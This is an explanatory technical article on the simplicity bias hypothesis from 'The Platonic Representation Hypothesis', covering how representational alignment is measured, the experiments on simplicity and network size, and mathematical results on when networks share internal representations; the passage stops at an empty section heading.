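# The Simplicity Bias Hypothesis in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis"

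## What the hypothesis says and how it depends on the capacity and multitask hypotheses

The simplicity bias hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why separately trained neural networks come to process data in similar ways. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them until the network does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks tend toward simple ways of fitting their data, that this tendency is stronger in bigger networks, and that big networks therefore end up in a smaller set of solutions. The argument depends on both of the paper's other proposed causes of growing similarity, which are the size of the networks and the number of tasks they have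 to perform.

### Representations and how to compare them

Each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, that represents the input. Inputs that the network treats as similar get vectors that point in similar directions. In a language model, for example, the vector for "dog" is fairly close to those for "pet" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses" (Quanta Magazine, *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, 2026).

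Comparing the vectors of two networks number by number makes no sense. The fourth number in one network has nothing to do with the fourth in another, and the lists may not even have the same length. Researchers therefore compare something one step removed, the kernel, which is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs within one network. If r(x) is the representation of input x, the entry for two inputs is the inner product

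$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle r(x_i), r(x_j) \rangle,$$

which one gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves every entry of the table as it was, so two networks that differ only in orientation have the same kernel. Alignment is the degree to which the kernels of two networks agree. Ilia Sucholutsky, an AI researcher at New York University, described the approach to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

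Huh and colleagues mostly measure alignment with a mutual nearest-neighbor score. For each input, they list the k inputs whose representations lie closest to it in one network, make the same list for the other network, and count the overlap:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{|S_1(i) \cap S_2(i)|}{k}.$$

The average over all inputs is the pair's score, from 0 (no shared neighbors) to 1 (all shared). The order of the neighbors within a list doesn't matter, and neither do the distances to inputs outside it. The method can also compare a vision model with a language model if each picture has a caption. The vision model gets the pictures and the language model gets the captions, so the two lists refer to the same items. With k = 10, a score of 0.16 means that the two networks share an average of 1.6 of an item's ten closest neighbors. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that alignment between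 vision and language models reached this level in a test on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Two random lists of ten from the other 1,023 items would share about 0.1 items on average. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with a lot left to explain.

### The thesis

The simplicity bias hypothesis supports a larger claim by Huh and colleagues. They argue that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their training objectives and kinds of data differ. The name "Platonic" comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know outside objects only by their shadows. Here the shadows are pictures and texts, and the outside objects are the events that produced them. The claim has two parts, and the first could be true without the second. The first is that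 capable networks come to represent data in similar ways, which earlier researchers had called the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's line about happy families. The second is that the representation they share is a model of the world rather than, say, of habits common to all the datasets. Simplicity bias mainly bears on the first part.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is a position paper that Huh and colleagues published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. It surveys earlier findings and adds new measurements, in which alignment rises as models become more capable. Isola, its senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half of the research community finds the thesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

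### One formula, three hypotheses

To explain the rise in alignment, the authors start from the general form of training in machine learning, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives as

$$f^* = \underset{f \in \mathcal{F}}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{dataset}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f, x)\big] + \mathcal{R}(f).$$

Here F is the function class, the set of all functions that a network of a given design and size can express. L(f, x) is the loss, which grows with the error of network f on example x, and E averages it over the dataset. R(f) is regularization, any pressure toward some functions over others that does not come from how well they fit the data. The trained network f* is the function in F that minimizes the sum of the average loss and R(f). Each hypothesis concerns one part of this formula.

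The multitask scaling hypothesis concerns the dataset and the loss. Every example and every task is a constraint, so fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. This is nearly a tautology when the larger set of tasks includes the smaller one, since any network that can do all the tasks in the larger set can also do those in the smaller. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" adds that common training objectives, such as predicting the next word across a huge body of text, already combine many tasks. It also restricts the argument to systems trained for many purposes, because a system built for one narrow purpose may do well with a shortcut that has little to do with how the world works.

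Capacity is the size of F, the set of functions a network can express. Suppose that a single best representation exists. Two small networks may both be unable to express it, in which case each learns its own approximation. Two large networks can both express it, and with enough data and good enough optimization both will find it. If the networks have different training objectives, the argument also assumes that those objectives have similar best solutions, as "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" states. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) states the capacity hypothesis more modestly. Larger networks allow more behaviors, so the sets of behaviors open to two different designs are more likely to overlap. An overlap makes agreement possible, but something else has to bring both networks into it.

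The simplicity bias hypothesis concerns the remaining term, R(f), which represents regularization. Engineers add explicit regularization to the training procedure. For example, weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Regularization is implicit when the design of the network or the training method makes some solutions more likely than others that fit equally well. R(f) then stands for a tendency rather than a penalty written in the code. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" appeals to both kinds but emphasizes the implicit kind, which it describes as deep networks naturally adhering to Occam's razor.

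### Four claims in one statement

Huh and colleagues state the hypothesis briefly. Deep networks tend to fit their data in simple ways, they write, and "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias." They conclude that as models grow, they should converge to "a smaller solution space". The argument they build on the hypothesis contains four claims, some better supported than others.

- Networks prefer simple fits. "Prefer" here means only that training ends at a simple solution more often than at a complicated one that fits the data as well. The authors cite seven works for this, from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of inductive inference to research on neural networks published in 2023.
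- The preference grows with size. The authors attach no citation to this. Two of the seven works do touch on it: Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, report a stronger preference for simple number sequences in larger versions of the language model GPT-3, and Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, find simpler representations in networks with more layers.
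- The set of solutions that training reaches therefore shrinks. This is an inference from the growing preference.
- Networks in that smaller set have similar representations. This too is an inference, and the authors leave it out of the formal statement, which stops at the smaller solution space. It enters through the title of the passage, "Convergence via Simplicity Bias".

The last of these steps is not automatic, because a set of solutions can become smaller without its members becoming more alike. If training could once end at any of a thousand solutions and now ends at one of two, the internal representations of those two may still have almost nothing in common.

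"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also never fixes a measure of simplicity, and the works it cites use several. For Goldblum and colleagues, a sequence is simple if a short program can produce it. In the study of network depth, a set of representations is simple if its vectors vary along only a few independent directions, and the study expressly makes no claim about the simplicity of the function the network computes. The difference matters for an argument that infers similar internal representations from simple fits, because a network can compute a simple function in a roundabout way. Cifuentes, restating the hypothesis two years later, writes of a tendency toward "structurally simple representations", which applies simplicity to the representations instead of the fit, and does not mention that the bias grows with model size.

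### What is left for simplicity to do

Huh and colleagues introduce simplicity bias to address a gap left by the capacity and multitask hypotheses. Two networks can give the same answers on all the training data and still work differently inside. For example, they write that it would not be surprising if a dog detector with a million parameters and one with a billion used quite different representations. They then ask what would stop the larger network from learning a needlessly complicated representation unique to it, and tentatively answer, "One key factor might be simplicity bias."

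To illustrate this gap, suppose two networks classify three photographs, one of a dog indoors, one of a dog outdoors and one of a cat indoors. Each network represents a photograph with two numbers and outputs "dog" or "cat" based only on the first, which is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. In network A, the second number is always 0. In network B, it is 3 for indoor photographs and −3 for outdoor ones, but no later part of the network uses it.

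| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | dog |
| Dog outdoors | (1, 0) | (1, −3) | dog |
| Cat indoors | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | cat |

Both networks answer correctly every time, so they have the same loss. But the indoor dog's nearest neighbor is the outdoor dog in network A and the indoor cat in network B, so with k = 1 the two networks score 0 on that photograph. More photographs of dogs and cats would not bring the networks into agreement, because the second number doesn't affect any answer. A larger function class would not either, since it would only leave room for more unused numbers.

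Regularization helps when one interior is plainly simpler than the other, as the hypothesis predicts. Under weight decay, the weights that produce network B's second number incur a penalty without lowering the loss, so training shrinks them toward zero and network B turns into network A. When two different interiors are equally simple, R(f) has the same value for both, and the choice between them depends on chance or the starting weights.

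Tasks can also help bring networks into agreement, by adding to what each network must represent. If both networks also had to report whether a photograph was taken indoors, network B would use its second number, and network A would have to acquire something like it. The two would again come to agree, but on a richer representation. A preference for simplicity needs this pressure from tasks because the simplest function gives the same output for every input, and networks could agree perfectly on that function and be useless. With only a few tasks to satisfy, the simplest adequate function may well be one of the shortcuts that "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts in narrow systems. The data and the tasks therefore have to rule out functions that are too simple before a preference for simple ones can lead to a useful shared representation.

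The simplicity bias hypothesis fits less easily with the capacity hypothesis. A bigger function class brings good solutions within reach, which is all the capacity hypothesis requires, but it also contains more ways to fit the same data. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges this in the caption to its diagram of the simplicity hypothesis. Suppose that a small network can fit a dataset in 10 distinct ways and a large network in 1,000. If training picked among them at random, two small networks would match one time in ten and two large ones one time in a thousand. Now suppose that training finds the simplest fit half of the time and otherwise picks at random among the rest. Two small networks then match about 28 percent of the time and two large ones 25 percent. A simplicity preference of constant strength therefore prevents most of the loss of agreement that extra capacity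 would cause, but it does not make large networks agree more than small ones. The preference has to be stronger in large networks to do that. If training finds the simplest fit nine times in ten in the large networks, they match 81 percent of the time.

The arithmetic leaves out the benefit of capacity when small networks cannot reach a good solution, and it counts two solutions as either identical or different, with nothing in between. Still, it shows that simplicity can explain why bigger networks agree more on the same data only if "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias" is true. Networks could also converge with size for other reasons. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives no citation for the claim that the bias grows with model size.

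The multitask hypothesis runs into the same difficulty when networks grow. Neuroscientists call a version of it the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions and that those solutions are more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) states the principle for "a fixed architecture size". In practice, developers enlarge the network and the training data together, so new tasks remove solutions while new parameters add them, and neither hypothesis determines which effect is larger. Yamins and Nayebi's proof that networks must align assumes a hard task and minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units. Large networks in use do not obviously meet that second condition, and Yamins and Nayebi leave checking it to future work. A simplicity bias might make the condition unnecessary, if it made a network with spare units behave like one without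 any.

### How much the authors rest on it

Huh and colleagues discuss the hypothesis only briefly. They illustrate it with a diagram, in which larger models cover more of the possible fits and the bias draws them to the simplest, but they run no experiment on it. Their alignment measurements compare trained models that differ in size, data and training method at once. When they sum up the argument before turning to what networks converge to, they credit "task and data pressures, combined with increasing model capacity" and don't mention simplicity. Their project page gives the same list. The omission may only be shorthand, but it is consistent with how tentatively they introduced the idea, using the word "might".

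Huh and colleagues' mathematical account of the endpoint doesn't rely on simplicity either. It concerns an idealized world of discrete events, which pictures and texts record without any loss of information. The learners in this world are contrastive: they learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that, with enough data and optimization, such a learner arrives at a kernel that equals the pointwise mutual information of the events, up to a constant. That quantity is the logarithm of how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. It is the same for pictures of the events as for texts about them, so both learners end up with the same kernel. The derivation needs no tie-break, because the contrastive loss acts directly on the inner products that make up the kernel, and fitting the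 data determines them. The dog detectors' loss, by contrast, depends only on the final answer and leaves the earlier layers partly undetermined, so a preference for simple solutions could affect what those layers learn.

In its discussion of the endpoint, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" conjectures that the shared representation might itself be relatively simple, if scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple functions. It cites *The Quark and the Jaguar*, a 1995 book by the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, for that view. The paper calls the conjecture "in line with" the simplicity bias hypothesis, but whether training prefers simple fits does not depend on whether the laws of nature are simple.

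## Experiments on whether networks prefer simple solutions, and whether size strengthens the preference

Whether bigger networks find simpler solutions depends on the measure of simplicity. The experiments variously measure the simplicity of the function a network computes, its internal representations, or its trained weights.

### Measures of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing the results of a million coin flips almost always takes a program about as long as the string itself. To apply the measure to a network, researchers list its outputs on a fixed set of inputs and treat the list as the string. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so they use a compression method instead, usually Lempel-Ziv, which builds a dictionary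 of patterns as it reads the string. A more repetitive string produces a smaller dictionary.

Effective rank applies to representations. It is the entropy

$$\rho = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i,$$

where the numbers σ̄ are the kernel's singular values, scaled to add up to 1. They show how strongly the representations vary along each independent direction. Four directions with equal shares give log 4, or about 1.39. If one direction has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the result is about 0.17.

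Effective dimensionality applies to the weights of a trained network. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the data have pinned the weights down in that direction. If the loss stays flat, they have not. The steepness in each independent direction is an eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. With a chosen constant α > 0, the effective dimensionality is

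$$N = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}.$$

Steep directions add nearly 1 to the sum and flat ones nearly 0. With eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1 and α = 1, the terms are about 0.91, 0.5 and 0.09, so N is 1.5, meaning the data determine only about one and a half of the network's three parameters. A known weakness of the measure is that, in many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the eigenvalues without changing any output.

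### Evidence for the preference

An early experiment on this preference involved no training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, drew a small network's weights at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven yes-or-no inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce ten billion different functions.

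In ten billion random draws of the weights, some functions came up again and again, and all the common ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function accounts for about 1 percent of draws and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that span is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude. To extend the result to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD is about equally likely to pick any weight setting that fits the data. Training would then find simple functions more often, because they take up more of the space of weights.

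The experiment could not show that this bias makes networks do well on new data, because the bias hardly varied. The network's units used the ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, switched to tanh, an S-shaped activation function with which larger starting weights weaken the bias. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the function to be learned was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made significantly more errors. This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. A strong bias gives each of them a probability of roughly 2^−K, so the two cancel. With a weaker bias, complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many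 more of them.

Two results from Mingard and colleagues bear on convergence. In one test, they allowed networks to learn only functions below a complexity ceiling. Once the ceiling was above the target's complexity, raising it further barely changed the strongly biased network's errors. So a strong preference for simple functions can make extra capacity nearly harmless, as the simplicity bias hypothesis requires. But a thousand training runs from different starting weights produced many different functions, even with the strong bias.

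The preference also appears outside toy problems. Goldblum and colleagues arranged tables of data on airline delays and clicks as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still favored the correct labels over random ones, although the "images" had no spatial structure.

### Low rank and the added linear layers

In the low-rank study, Huh and colleagues looked at representations instead of functions. They drew random weights 4,096 times for networks of 1 to 16 layers, each 32 units wide, and computed the effective rank of the kernel over 256 random inputs. Adding layers shifted the whole distribution toward lower rank. After training to zero error, deeper networks still had lower-rank representations. The pattern held for linear networks under six search methods, including one that kept the best of 100,000 random draws. It also held when shallow networks started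 from weights as low in rank as those of a 32-layer network, because they moved back to higher rank during training.

Ordinary layers also enlarge the set of functions a network can express, so depth mixes simplicity with capacity. To separate the two, the study added layers that have no activation function. A layer of this kind only multiplies its input by a matrix. Two in a row compute

$$W_2 W_1 x = W_e x,$$

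and the product W₂W₁ is itself a single matrix. As long as the intermediate layer is wide enough, the longer network can express exactly the same functions as the shorter one.

Training nevertheless reaches a different solution. When a single weight is written as a product ab, a small change in a changes the product in proportion to b, so products that are already large change quickly and those near zero hardly move. Training therefore tends to build up a few strong directions and leave the others weak, which makes the solution low-rank.

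Huh and colleagues tried this on a network with four convolutional layers, the standard kind for images, and two fully connected ones. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Expanding every layer by a factor of four raised accuracy on new photographs from 57.0 to 63.5 percent, while a factor of eight raised it to only 61.5. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, a factor of two added 1.8 percentage points for a network with 8 layers and 0.4 for one with 18. Networks with 34 or more layers showed no noticeable gain. Too strong a bias can also prevent a good fit. When the task was to learn a linear function with many independent directions, shallow networks reached zero training error but deep ones did not.

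In the training formula, the extra layers strengthen R(f) but don't change F, so the experiments are good evidence that one can increase a simplicity bias without changing capacity. They are weaker evidence that low rank caused the better accuracy, because an explicit penalty on effective rank raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to only 57.2 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for doubled layers. The experiments also measured only rank and accuracy, and didn't test whether two such networks agree with each other.

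Minyoung Huh himself later linked the low-rank finding to agreement between networks in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (Huh, 2024). He presents the Platonic representation hypothesis as building on that finding, and predicts that AI systems will converge "toward not only simple representational kernels but also a common one". This link gives the simplicity bias a definite measure, the rank of the kernel. His wording also treats simple and common as separate properties, and low rank alone doesn't guarantee that two networks use the same few directions.

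### The case that bigger means simpler

The most direct argument that the preference grows with size appeared a year after "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", in Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). Wilson argues that adding parameters makes a network more flexible and also strengthens its bias toward solutions that compress well. His evidence is that larger models can take up less memory than smaller ones when stored after training, that they have fewer effective parameters, and that larger language models generate simpler sequences. He co-authored the studies he cites for the last two findings.

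He relies on Maddox, Benton and Wilson's *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) for effective parameters. They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-100 with increasingly wide layers. Effective dimensionality rose until the network could fit the training data almost perfectly, then fell as width increased further, and so did the error on new data. A separate experiment varied width and depth independently in convolutional networks. Wide but shallow networks fit the training data with high effective dimensionality and did badly on new photographs, while added depth lowered the dimensionality. Whether more parameters meant a simpler solution therefore depended on where they were added.

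For sequences, he relies on Goldblum and colleagues, who defined small languages of formulas that generate lists of numbers. In such a language, one can find the shortest formula for a list directly instead of using a proxy for its complexity. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to lists with short formulas. The "bigger and better" versions had a stronger preference for such lists, but they had also learned more from human text, where orderly number sequences are presumably common, so the stronger preference may be partly learned. Untrained GPT models share the preference, so training is not its only source, but the comparison between sizes used trained models.

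Wilson explains the effect by noting that flat solutions fill a larger volume of the space of possible weights, because their weights can change a good deal without raising the loss. Suppose each weight can vary over a range of 0.9 around a flat solution and 0.5 around a sharp one. The flat region is then about 360 times as large with 10 weights, and more than 10^25 times as large with 100. Training would be far more likely to end in the flat region, and flat solutions usually compress better because they don't require precise weights. Wilson supports this with experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the data. These networks generalized competitively with those trained by SGD. Still, he calls the reason for the stronger bias in larger models a "fascinating open question", and offers the volume argument as one of several clues.

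### The case that components matter more than size

Valle Pérez and colleagues had instead argued that once a network can express all the functions in question, extra parameters should hardly change how probable each function is. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested many network designs by drawing random weights and evaluating each network on a grid of points. They measured complexity by how rapidly the output varied across the grid, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The measures largely agreed.

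Width did not affect the complexity of the functions that networks computed. ReLU networks computed simple functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and with weight size. Two common components, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread), lowered complexity. Multiplying internal signals by one another, as language models do in their attention layers, raised it. Teney and colleagues also built a network from sine waves that had no preference for low frequencies. It was trainable but practically useless on new data.

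The studies disagree partly because they enlarge different things and look for simplicity in different places.

| Study | What grows | What is measured | Result of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Number of layers | Effective rank of representations | Simpler |
| Maddox and colleagues | Width of an 18-layer network | Effective dimensionality of trained weights | Simpler, once the network fits the data |
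| Goldblum and colleagues | Version of GPT-3 | Formula length of likely sequences | Simpler |
| Teney and colleagues | Width | Complexity of untrained functions | No change |
| Teney and colleagues | Number of layers | Complexity of untrained functions | No change with ReLU, more complex with tanh or sine |

The findings conflict most clearly on depth in tanh networks. The low-rank study found that depth made representations simpler, while the study of random networks found that it made functions more complex. Both can be true, since a network can compress its inputs onto a few directions and still have an output that changes abruptly along them. The low-rank result also comes from trained networks, and the other from untrained ones, some with unusually large weights.

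The results on width are also logically compatible, because Teney and colleagues averaged over all random weights, whereas Wilson's argument concerns only the weights that fit the data. Even so, if width doesn't change the overall mix of functions, the volume argument is incomplete without a further reason why greater width would shift the mix among good fits toward simple ones.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" describes the bias as something deep networks have naturally. The evidence on components suggests that engineers introduced it, mostly unintentionally, by keeping the designs that worked. Large models might share the bias because they use ReLU-like activations, residual connections and normalization, rather than because they are large.

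A network's preference for simple solutions helps on some tasks but lowers accuracy on others, and changing the activation function can weaken it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used an outer training loop to adjust the shape of the activation function while an inner loop trained the network. On image classification, the best learned activations performed about as well as ReLU, and those that started from ReLU stayed close to it. When the task was changed to regression, with networks predicting each image's category number as a quantity, the learned activations did clearly better than ReLU, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activations closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees, and the best level of complexity varied by dataset.

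### More data can favor complex solutions

Developers usually enlarge the training data along with the network, and more data can work against simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as sending a dataset's labels in as few bits as possible. The sender pays once to describe a model and then pays again for every label the model predicts badly. With N examples, the part of the cost that depends on the model is

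$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where L(p) is the length of the model's description and D(p) is the average number of bits it wastes per example. Suppose a shortcut costs 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a better rule costs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 2,250 examples, and the better rule is cheaper from then on.

The experiments trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit in a picture was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. With few examples, networks relied on color, and with more they relied on shape. In another version, small watermarks gave the answer more reliably than shape, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use them. With enough data, networks switched from shape to watermarks. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for these switches had a correlation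 of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually rather than at a single point.

Dividing the sum of the total loss and L(p) by N gives the average loss plus L(p)/N. This has the same form as the training formula, with a simplicity term that shrinks as N grows. In the limit, simplicity only breaks ties between equally good fits. This is compatible with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which needs a tie-break, but it rules out the stronger idea that scaling up makes solutions simpler overall. More data could also make two networks less alike if their training collections had different watermarks, because each network would learn details useless to the other.

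### Simple in which language?

Every measure of simplicity depends on a choice of description language. A particular string of a million random digits is extremely simple in a programming language that has a one-letter command for printing it. The standard reply is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other, so a string's Kolmogorov complexity in two languages differs by at most a constant (the invariance theorem). Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that this helps less than it seems to. For two fixed languages, the constant matters less as strings get longer, but for any given string, one can choose languages that make the difference as large as one likes.

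The claim that deep networks prefer simple fits cannot be false unless a measure of simplicity is chosen in advance. Any method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, which gives shorter descriptions to whatever the method assigns higher probability. Every learner therefore has a simplicity bias in some language, including the sine-wave network whose functions look like noise. Sterkenburg applies this argument to the work of Mingard and colleagues. He accepts that their networks favor functions that a popular compression method also favors, and finds that interesting, but sees little meaning in treating the result as an approximation to a universal kind of simplicity.

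The choice of simplicity measure may matter less in practice than the objection implies. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that probable functions were also simple by two other measures, the size of the smallest logical expression for the function and how little its output changed when an input changed. But the results on depth and width show that not all measures agree, so whether bigger networks find simpler solutions depends on the measure.

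Convergence requires different networks to share a standard of simplicity, though that standard need not be universal. Teney and colleagues show that networks with different standards can learn to rely on different features of the same data. They trained networks on collages that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where either half was enough to give the right answer. With ReLU, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy from the photograph alone was no better than chance. With an activation function tuned for the purpose, the same design shifted toward the photograph, although with long enough training it came to rely mainly on the digit again.

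## Mathematical results and small networks that test whether simple solutions look alike inside

Even if training always ended at a simple solution, networks would converge only if simple solutions also had similar internal representations. For small or simplified networks, researchers can work out which solutions fit the data equally well and compare their hidden layers directly.

### How far the outputs determine the last layer

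Language models and many image classifiers end in the same way. The last layer turns an input x into a vector f(x), and each possible answer y (a word or a category) has a vector g(y) of its own. The probability of y is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

If two such networks assign exactly the same probabilities for every input and meet a diversity condition, their last layers match up to a linear map, meaning that one invertible matrix A turns the vectors of one network into those of the other. The diversity condition is that the input vectors and the answer vectors each vary in every available direction. This excludes cases like the dog and cat classifier whose second number affected no answer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from this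 known theorem.

A linear match is weaker than a matching kernel. If three inputs have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first input's nearest neighbor is the second. Tripling the first number of every input vector and dividing the first number of every answer vector by three leaves all the probabilities the same, but the first input's nearest neighbor is now the third. Identical outputs therefore don't guarantee identical neighbors, even in the last layer.

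Separately trained networks almost never have identical outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical outputs guarantee much less similarity inside the networks than identical ones do. In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the answer vectors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius ρ, and each input vector points closer to the correct answer's vector than to any other. A second network is made by shuffling the answers around the circle and moving each input vector with its answer. As ρ grows, both networks put almost all the probability on the correct answer, so their outputs become nearly the same. But the clusters of inputs are still in a different order, and for some shuffles no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

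This can happen because the usual measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, weights each disagreement by the probability of the answer. A thousandfold disagreement between two networks about an answer with a probability of one in a million hardly changes the divergence. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a score of linear similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, never rose above 0.001. The standard training loss weights errors in the same way, so two networks can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss and still have dissimilar last layers.

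A preference for small vectors would not favor either network, because both networks' vectors have the same lengths. Simplicity would have to work through the earlier layers, which may produce some arrangements more easily than others. There is a hint of this in an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, who trained ten networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each network had only two numbers in its last layer. Cats were next to dogs and automobiles next to trucks in all ten, but airplanes were next to birds in only five. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating very similar categories would reduce accuracy, while other categories can go in several equally good places.

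Two of these networks had nearly equal losses on new photographs (1.19 and 1.18) but a linear similarity of only 0.55. They are an imperfect example of the theorem because the divergence between them, about 1.1, is not small. The clusters also have to form a ring in two dimensions, with just two neighbors each, a restriction that doesn't apply to a last layer with hundreds of numbers.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) does prove a guarantee, using a different measure of closeness. It compares logits, the raw scores f(x)·g(y) before they are converted to probabilities. If two networks have close enough logits, their last layers must nearly match up to a linear map. A small KL divergence guarantees close logits only if no probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the squared distance between logits can be as large as 4(log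 τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 100 possible answers, τ can be at most 0.01, so this factor is at least about 8,500. In practice, low training loss therefore provides almost no guarantee, and any agreement between real networks needs another explanation.

### Wider networks agreed more

Nielsen and colleagues found some agreement of this kind in a small experiment for their 2025 paper. They scattered 20,000 random points on a plane, divided the plane into wedges, and gave opposite wedges the same label. The networks had three layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units and again ended in two numbers. The researchers trained each version from twenty random starting points and kept the networks with over 90 percent accuracy. Wider networks had closer outputs and more similar last layers. The distance used to compare outputs does bound the difference between representations when it is small enough.

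Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the biases of larger networks may promote similarity, which is close to the simplicity bias hypothesis. But width also increases capacity, so the narrow networks may have agreed less only because each approximated the wedges differently. The accuracy filter doesn't rule this out, because networks with 91 percent and 99 percent accuracy both pass it. With 18 labels, 10 of the 20 networks passed at width 64 and 19 at width 256.

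The experiment also did not measure simplicity. Repeating it with the added linear layers from the low-rank study could separate the two causes, because those layers strengthen a simplicity bias without changing what a network can express.

### A proof for linear networks

Linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix, allow a more exact test. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that SGD can make every hidden layer of one such network match every hidden layer of another, up to a rotation and an overall scale.

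The two networks may differ in width and depth, but they learn the same target, y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise in the labels. They receive different views of the data, Z_A x and Z_B x. Z_A and Z_B are invertible, so neither view loses information. Other fixed matrices before and after the trained layers represent the rest of a larger network.

The proof begins with the freedom that the loss leaves open. For any invertible matrix T,

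$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 T^{-1})(T W_1),$$

so one can multiply the hidden vectors by T and undo the change in the next layer. The network computes the same function, but its kernel changes unless T is a rotation. There are infinitely many solutions with the lowest possible loss, and almost all of them fail to match a given network.

SGD does not treat these solutions equally. Because it takes steps of a finite size η, it behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

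$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell\|^2,$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and ∇ℓ is its gradient, the direction and strength with which that example pulls on the weights. Since the labels are noisy, single examples keep pulling even when the average loss is as low as it can get. The second term penalizes strong pulls. When η is very small, the penalty only breaks ties among the solutions with the lowest loss.

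The gradient for a layer depends on the size of the vector coming in and the size of the error signal coming back. If the hidden vectors grow in some direction, the layer above them has larger gradients. That layer can then use smaller weights, so it sends a weaker error signal back and the layer below has smaller gradients. The penalty is lowest where the two effects balance in every direction. When Ziyin and Chuang combine this balance with the requirement that the network compute Vx, the Z matrices and the other fixed matrices cancel out. The hidden representation then depends only on the target, the spread of the data and the label noise, all of which both networks share.

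### Weight decay breaks the agreement

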